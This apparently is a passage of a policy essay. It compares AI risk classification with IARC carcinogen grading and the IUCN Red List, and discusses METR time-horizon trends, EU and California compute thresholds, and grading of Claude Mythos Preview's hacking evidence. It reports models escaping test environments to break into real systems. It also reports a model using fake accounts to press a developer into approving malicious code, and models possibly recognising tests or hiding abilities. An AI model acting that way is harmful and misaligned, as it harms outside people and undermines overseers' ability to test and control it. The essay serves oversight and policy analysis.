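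The same group put very hot drinks, above 65°C, in Group 2A for cancer of the oesophagus. This separated the temperature from the drink, which the 1991 label had not done. Very hot drinks are now on the high-priority list because of new human studies, so their classification may change too.

Only the evidence about coffee had changed in those 25 years. A species' category can also improve because the species itself has recovered, but even then the change is often unwelcome. Akçakaya and colleagues report disputes in which people saw a lower category as a threat to the conservation work behind the recovery. A body should lower labels anyway, because people will stop believing a warning that can never be withdrawn. An AI model's label might be lowered after better tests, if the developer had assigned the higher one only because it couldn't rule the danger out. New safeguards would not be a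 good enough reason to lower it, because they don't change the hazard itself.

### Seventeen doublings

These timetables suit chemicals and species, which change slowly or not at all. The best-known measure of AI's pace is the "time horizon", from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes in early 2025. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

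IARC plans five years ahead, so the sum is:

60 months ÷ 3.6 months = 16.7 doublings

2^16.7 ≈ 100,000

The trend does not justify concluding that AI will be 100,000 times as capable in five years. Multiplying 27 hours by 100,000 gives a task that would take one person more than a thousand years. Nobody has tests for tasks that long, or a good reason to think the trend will last until then. The factor also depends heavily on the doubling time. At the older rate of seven months, there are about 8.6 doublings in five years, and the factor falls from 100,000 to about 380.

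The ability to do longer tasks also doesn't directly make a model more dangerous. A model that can do a month of accounting unaided is no closer to making a pathogen. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and a 50% success rate would be useless for much real work. In the 2025 paper, the horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

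The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The reanalysis could not check whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, a possible source of bias, because METR had not published the necessary data.

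The exact rate hardly matters for setting a review cycle. Even at the slow rate, task length would double eight times between reviews if an authority looked at its tests every five years. At the current rate, it would double almost four times, or increase about fifteenfold, in the fourteen months that IARC took over PFOA. With annual reviews, it would still increase tenfold between reports.

### Two numbers that are getting old

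The compute thresholds in the EU and California show how a number can age even when the law around it is sensible.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 floating-point operations | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| What counts | Computing used to improve the model before release, including the production of synthetic training data | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
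| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | The Legislature |
| Models below it | The Commission can still designate them | Not covered |

Both laws count later training as well as the first training run. If they counted only the first run, developers could easily stay under the threshold, because they now add much of a model's skill later through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

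In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but that other major companies would probably cross it soon. It also warned that more efficient methods could produce riskier models below the threshold. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to California's way of counting. One reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold.

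A developer that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations remains a "frontier developer" under SB 53. But it must publish a report on a new model, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment, only if that model is also above the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and it turns out to be better at hacking than any person or other model. The model would automatically fall into the EU's systemic-risk category, but California would not require the company to publish the report. Anthropic publishes risk assessments of its models anyway, but the law was supposed to make this compulsory.

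Gains in efficiency widen the gap. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 10^25 in 2027. The threshold would have to fall tenfold in those two years to keep covering models of the same ability. But computing also gets cheaper, so more ordinary models cross any fixed threshold, and their developers will ask the authorities to raise it. The same threshold can be too high for some models and too low for others, because computing is only a proxy for danger.

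Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that "frontier model" continues to mean a model "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the frontier moves to 10^27 operations and the threshold follows, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that can help a novice make a weapon would drop out of the category, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. The Department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those are good reasons to keep some kind of compute threshold, but not to use it to define which models are dangerous.

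The Department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but its sponsors dropped that provision to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation. It would have kept the original definition in force until the agency acted (AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*), so the state would have had a threshold even if the agency was slow.

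The EU's arrangement is better. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technical progress, such as more efficient algorithms, and the Commission can meanwhile designate a dangerous model that falls below it. But the Act sets no deadline for amending the threshold, and the American species cases show that officials can take a long time even when they have both the power to revise and a deadline.

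### What should change, and when

The Red List's split between stable criteria and updatable guidance suits AI well. The definition of the harm should stay fixed so that people can compare a model from 2026 with one from 2030. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by its deaths, injuries and damage, and faster chips or better training don't make that definition out of date. The tests, warning scores and compute threshold should go in guidance that a named authority can update within weeks.

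The authority should run each new test on some older models before it retires the old test. Otherwise nobody will know whether a newer model scored higher because it is more dangerous or because the test is easier. This would apply IUCN's sixth condition on a much faster schedule.

A calendar is not enough either. A routine review every six months would still allow the time horizon to triple in between, so some events should start a review at once:

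- a model escapes its test environment or attacks an outside system
- models reach the top score on a test, so that it can't tell them apart any more
- a model below the compute threshold matches the dangerous abilities of those above it
- an outside researcher submits strong new evidence, as IARC's advisers allow for.

California has already held an ad hoc review of this kind. Before the Department of Technology's first annual report was due, the governor convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Their recommendations came out in November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for every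 AI company, order a shutdown in an emergency, and be allowed to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These changes to the criteria and duties need legislation, but a change to a compute threshold shouldn't have to wait for it.

Companies are also discussing triggers for review. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each developer set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. The review would come when the models improved, however long that took. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would not account for what a model learned in that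 stage.

### The danger of flexible rules

The obvious objection to quick revision is that officials who can tighten a rule in a month can also loosen it in a month. Lobbyists need to persuade only a few people, and a change to a technical annex rarely makes the news. Successive administrations have removed and restored the words about economic impact in the Endangered Species Act's regulations, while the Act itself has not changed. Anthropic's safety policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in under five months.

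Fixed rules have the opposite defect. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Entrenchment gets worse as a rule spreads. New York and Illinois have already adopted frameworks similar to California's, so a mistake in one law may soon need correcting in three. A numerical limit fixed in statute also gives no protection if AI systems can fall outside it, as the Claude models seem to have done without any lobbying.

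On balance, the thresholds and tests should be easy to change, but easier to tighten than to loosen. The authority could lower a threshold or add a test immediately and explain the change afterwards. Before raising a threshold or dropping a test, it would have to publish its reasons and the results of the old and new rules on the same set of models, then wait for outside scientists to comment. This would stop an official from quietly weakening the rules.

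If only requests to raise a label had a deadline, the system would be biased towards strictness, and harmless models could pile up in the dangerous category over the years. Coffee drinkers could ignore coffee's Group 2B label for 25 years with little consequence, but a company can't ignore a label that holds up its product. Requests to lower a label therefore need a deadline as well, perhaps three months, after which different experts would take over.

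## What makes an AI system harder to classify than a chemical or a species?

A classification body has to decide exactly what it is classifying and then find evidence about it. IARC rarely struggles with either, because a chemical such as PFOA has a fixed formula and the research on it is public. An AI model has no such formula and can change from one month to the next, and its developer holds most of the evidence.

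Most of these difficulties arose with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but decided not to offer it to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that selected technology and security companies would get access instead, and that OpenAI was planning a similar restricted release.

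### A model, a product or a capability?

The name "Mythos Preview" referred to two models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some sceptics compared the early version with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found little difference and concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating. They were right about the early version, but Anthropic's partners were using the stronger one.

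A model's capabilities also depend on the tools and computing time that people give it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated networks. In each attempt, the model could process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words). It was still making progress when it reached that limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget could probably achieve more with the same model.

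Assessors also can't go by what a developer built a model for. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

An authority could designate the underlying model, the product that customers use, or a capability. Designating the model fits the idea of a hazard, because the model's abilities remain when someone removes the safeguards. Designating the product comes closer to the idea of risk. A capability is a good criterion for deciding what to designate, but it should not be the thing designated, because an authority can't impose duties such as incident reporting on a capability.

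IARC has faced milder versions of this problem. It classifies work as a painter as a single agent, although the paints that painters use change. Its dispute with European regulators over glyphosate was partly about whether to assess the pure chemical or the mixture that farmers spray. It eventually assessed coffee separately from the temperature at which people drink it. An AI label could similarly specify the version, tools and computing budget that the assessors used. The label would soon be out of date, but another IARC practice offers a partial remedy. IARC's rules let it place a chemical in Group 2A because the chemical belongs to a class of known or probable carcinogens. Similarly, a new version of a dangerous model could keep the previous version's category until someone tested it.

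In a June progress report, the testing organisation METR (2026) favoured assessing a company periodically over assessing one model at its release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the AI agents they were using internally. Assessing the whole company suits dangers that arise inside it, where staff may use several models at once and give them wide access. It is less useful to a hospital or bank that wants to know about the particular model it is about to buy.

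### The maker holds the evidence

The strongest models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in tests. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model shows that this is true. A body that followed IARC's rule and relied on published studies would have almost no evidence about these models.

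Developers do not always know what their own records contain. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

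A company also decides how to word what it tells the public. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes a less certain sentence from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both sentences are consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, which was just below two, but the difference matters when a company's own threshold may be close to the estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

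### What METR saw in October

METR had published a review of another part of the same Risk Report on 20 October. In that part, Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

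The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because they trusted the safeguards or the training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

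These conclusions are compatible because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe poses little risk whatever its aims are, so a reviewer can accept "low risk" without knowing them. That reassurance stops holding as models improve. In IARC's terms, METR had found the evidence on misalignment inadequate, which is different from finding evidence that misalignment was absent.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports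 that the model had automated any important field. An assessor of an internal model has no such public record to use.

The October reviewers had little access, but Anthropic removed nothing from what they wrote. METR had far more access in November for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

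An AI authority will have to use companies' unpublished studies, as the EPA did for the pesticide glyphosate. But the EPA can demand studies as a condition of approving a product, whereas METR, which evaluates AI models, saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

### A failed test proves little

In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", an AISI test that simulates a network built around the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that a newer version had completed the same network in three of ten attempts.

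Even ten straight failures would leave a lot of room for doubt. Suppose a model can complete an attack once in every twenty tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So testers would miss the ability more often than not. If each try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty tries would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50). A low score should reassure a developer only if its testers tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

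IARC treats negative results as a sign of safety only when several good studies agree across the full range of exposures. The equivalent for AI would be several good tests that agree across the range of tools and budgets attackers might have. Few negative results about AI models would meet that standard today.

An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, unlike a rat in a cancer study. In the summer of 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, a hacking exercise with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used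 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were in a test.

A regulator would need to know which explanation was correct, because only the first gives much reason to expect good behaviour outside the laboratory, but could not tell from the scores alone. Among the limitations in its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes and have stronger hidden abilities.

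Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model behave well. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that mistakes real computers for part of an exercise may attack them more freely.

### Classifying without a catastrophe

There are no outcomes to study for the worst harms from AI systems. The methods of IARC and the Red List solve part of this problem, because both have classified things before the worst happened.

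IARC could rely on mechanistic evidence for PFOA because scientists had studied more than a hundred agents that cause cancer and knew how carcinogens typically act. The Red List's simulations similarly depend on data from the many populations that biologists have watched shrink. AI researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to work out the warning signs.

These methods suit cyberattacks best and loss of control least. People have carried out thousands of cyberattacks, and investigators know the steps. If a model can perform each step and link them in a realistic network, an assessor has good grounds to worry before any real victim appears. For loss of control, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science "nascent" and points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies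 report results on tests of good behaviour, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests.

Smaller incidents can provide some of the missing evidence. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests are like benign tumours in a rat study, which IARC usually counts only as limited evidence. They show that models sometimes harm outsiders without being asked to, but not how likely a much larger harm is. They are still worth counting consistently, by severity and number of runs, so that an authority can see whether they are becoming more common.

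### Can the authority publish its reasons?

IARC publishes the studies behind its classifications, and reading them doesn't make it easier to give someone cancer. A full account of why an AI model is dangerous could include instructions for causing harm. Carlini and colleagues faced this problem with Mythos Preview in April, when over 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Describing those flaws would have helped criminals exploit them.

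Anthropic used a partial solution from cryptography. For some of the flaws, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once the document is public, anyone can check that the two match. Anthropic promised to replace each code with the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's owners. This prevents the company from inventing or rewriting its evidence afterwards. But it doesn't let anyone judge the evidence until the documents are released, which could be as late as August, too late for a panel that had to decide in April.

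An authority can safely publish the details of a software flaw once people have fixed it, but a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. For biology, the authority might have to show its full reasons only to vetted reviewers and publish the grade, the kind of test and any dissent. AISI already works a little like this with hacking, since it publishes how many stages of an attack a model completed without explaining how to carry out the attack.

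Cotra objects to relying on private judgement because nobody can develop safety standards from evidence they cannot see. This is a strong argument against secrecy that protects a company more than the public. A company may keep a detail confidential because it would help criminals or because it would help competitors, but the second reason is weaker. Anthropic's reason for its November redactions mainly concerned competitors, although the company could answer that faster competitors would also make AI more dangerous. An outside authority should judge whether such reasons justify secrecy, because the developer has an interest in the answer.

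Secrecy hinders defenders too. Anthropic at first limited what its partners could share about threats they had found with Mythos. In May it let them share the information with others who might have the same weaknesses, according to Threatbeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), which cites Reuters.

### Grading the evidence on Mythos

If an outside panel had applied IARC's method to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it would first have needed a precise question, such as whether the model could carry out a damaging attack on a company's network without human help.

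The closest equivalent to human cancer data would be data on damage from real attacks. Only Anthropic and its chosen partners had the model, so the lack of known victims was very weak evidence of safety, and the grade for this evidence would have been "inadequate".

Attacks on simulated networks resemble animal experiments, because testers control the conditions but the target is only a stand-in for the real one. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. No earlier model had finished it. IARC usually grades a single positive experiment as "limited" evidence. Anthropic's system card also describes an outside test in which the model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network, but it does not name the tester, so the panel could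 not have told whether this was a second experiment. In May the newer version completed the company network attack in six of ten attempts and the attack on another simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three. Those results would satisfy something like IARC's requirement of tumours in two species.

Tests of separate skills are closest to mechanistic evidence. Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the test used real Firefox code but left out some of the browser's defences, and that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Testing real code without all its defences is comparable to an experiment on human cells in a dish, which are real human tissue without the body's protection. AISI's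 own puzzles are more artificial, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of those at expert level. Together, the two sets of results would support a grade of "strong".

| Kind of evidence | Nearest IARC stream | Grade in April | Grade in mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from real attacks | Cancer in humans | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Complete attacks on simulated networks | Cancer in animals | Limited | Sufficient |
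| Separate hacking skills | Mechanistic | Strong | Strong |
| Result under IARC's table | | Group 2B, "possibly" | Group 2A, "probably" |

The model's category would have gone up within weeks, though the partners apparently had the stronger version all along. AISI's April results seem to have come from the early version.

The May result also depends on Anthropic's evidence. If the panel had rejected the Firefox test because outsiders could not repeat it, the mechanistic evidence would have come only from artificial puzzles, and the panel, following the table, would have kept the model at "possibly". By June the panel would have had more evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including new ones built from real flaws in browsers and the Linux operating system. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning flaws into attacks, with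 a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

The panel could reasonably have dropped "probably" and said that the model was able to take over a small, badly defended network. Experimenters cannot remove the differences between a rat and a person, but they can run the same software on a simulated network as on a real one. The panel could not have said much about well-defended networks, because AISI's networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Anthropic's system card mentions a harder outside test in which the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The model had limited time and computing power, so that failure does not settle whether it could defeat strong defenses.

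The panel also could not have been sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were searching much harder than before. Spending is a confounder here, as smoking was in the opium studies, so IARC would call this evidence "limited". In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

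The panel could not have used any of these grades to decide whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model. That depends on how many people would misuse it, how fast defenders could repair their software, and how soon a rival would release something similar. Anthropic had no written threshold for withholding the model either, and it notes in the system card that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

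A panel that relied on published evidence would also have started late, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, the company held a 24-hour internal review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems.
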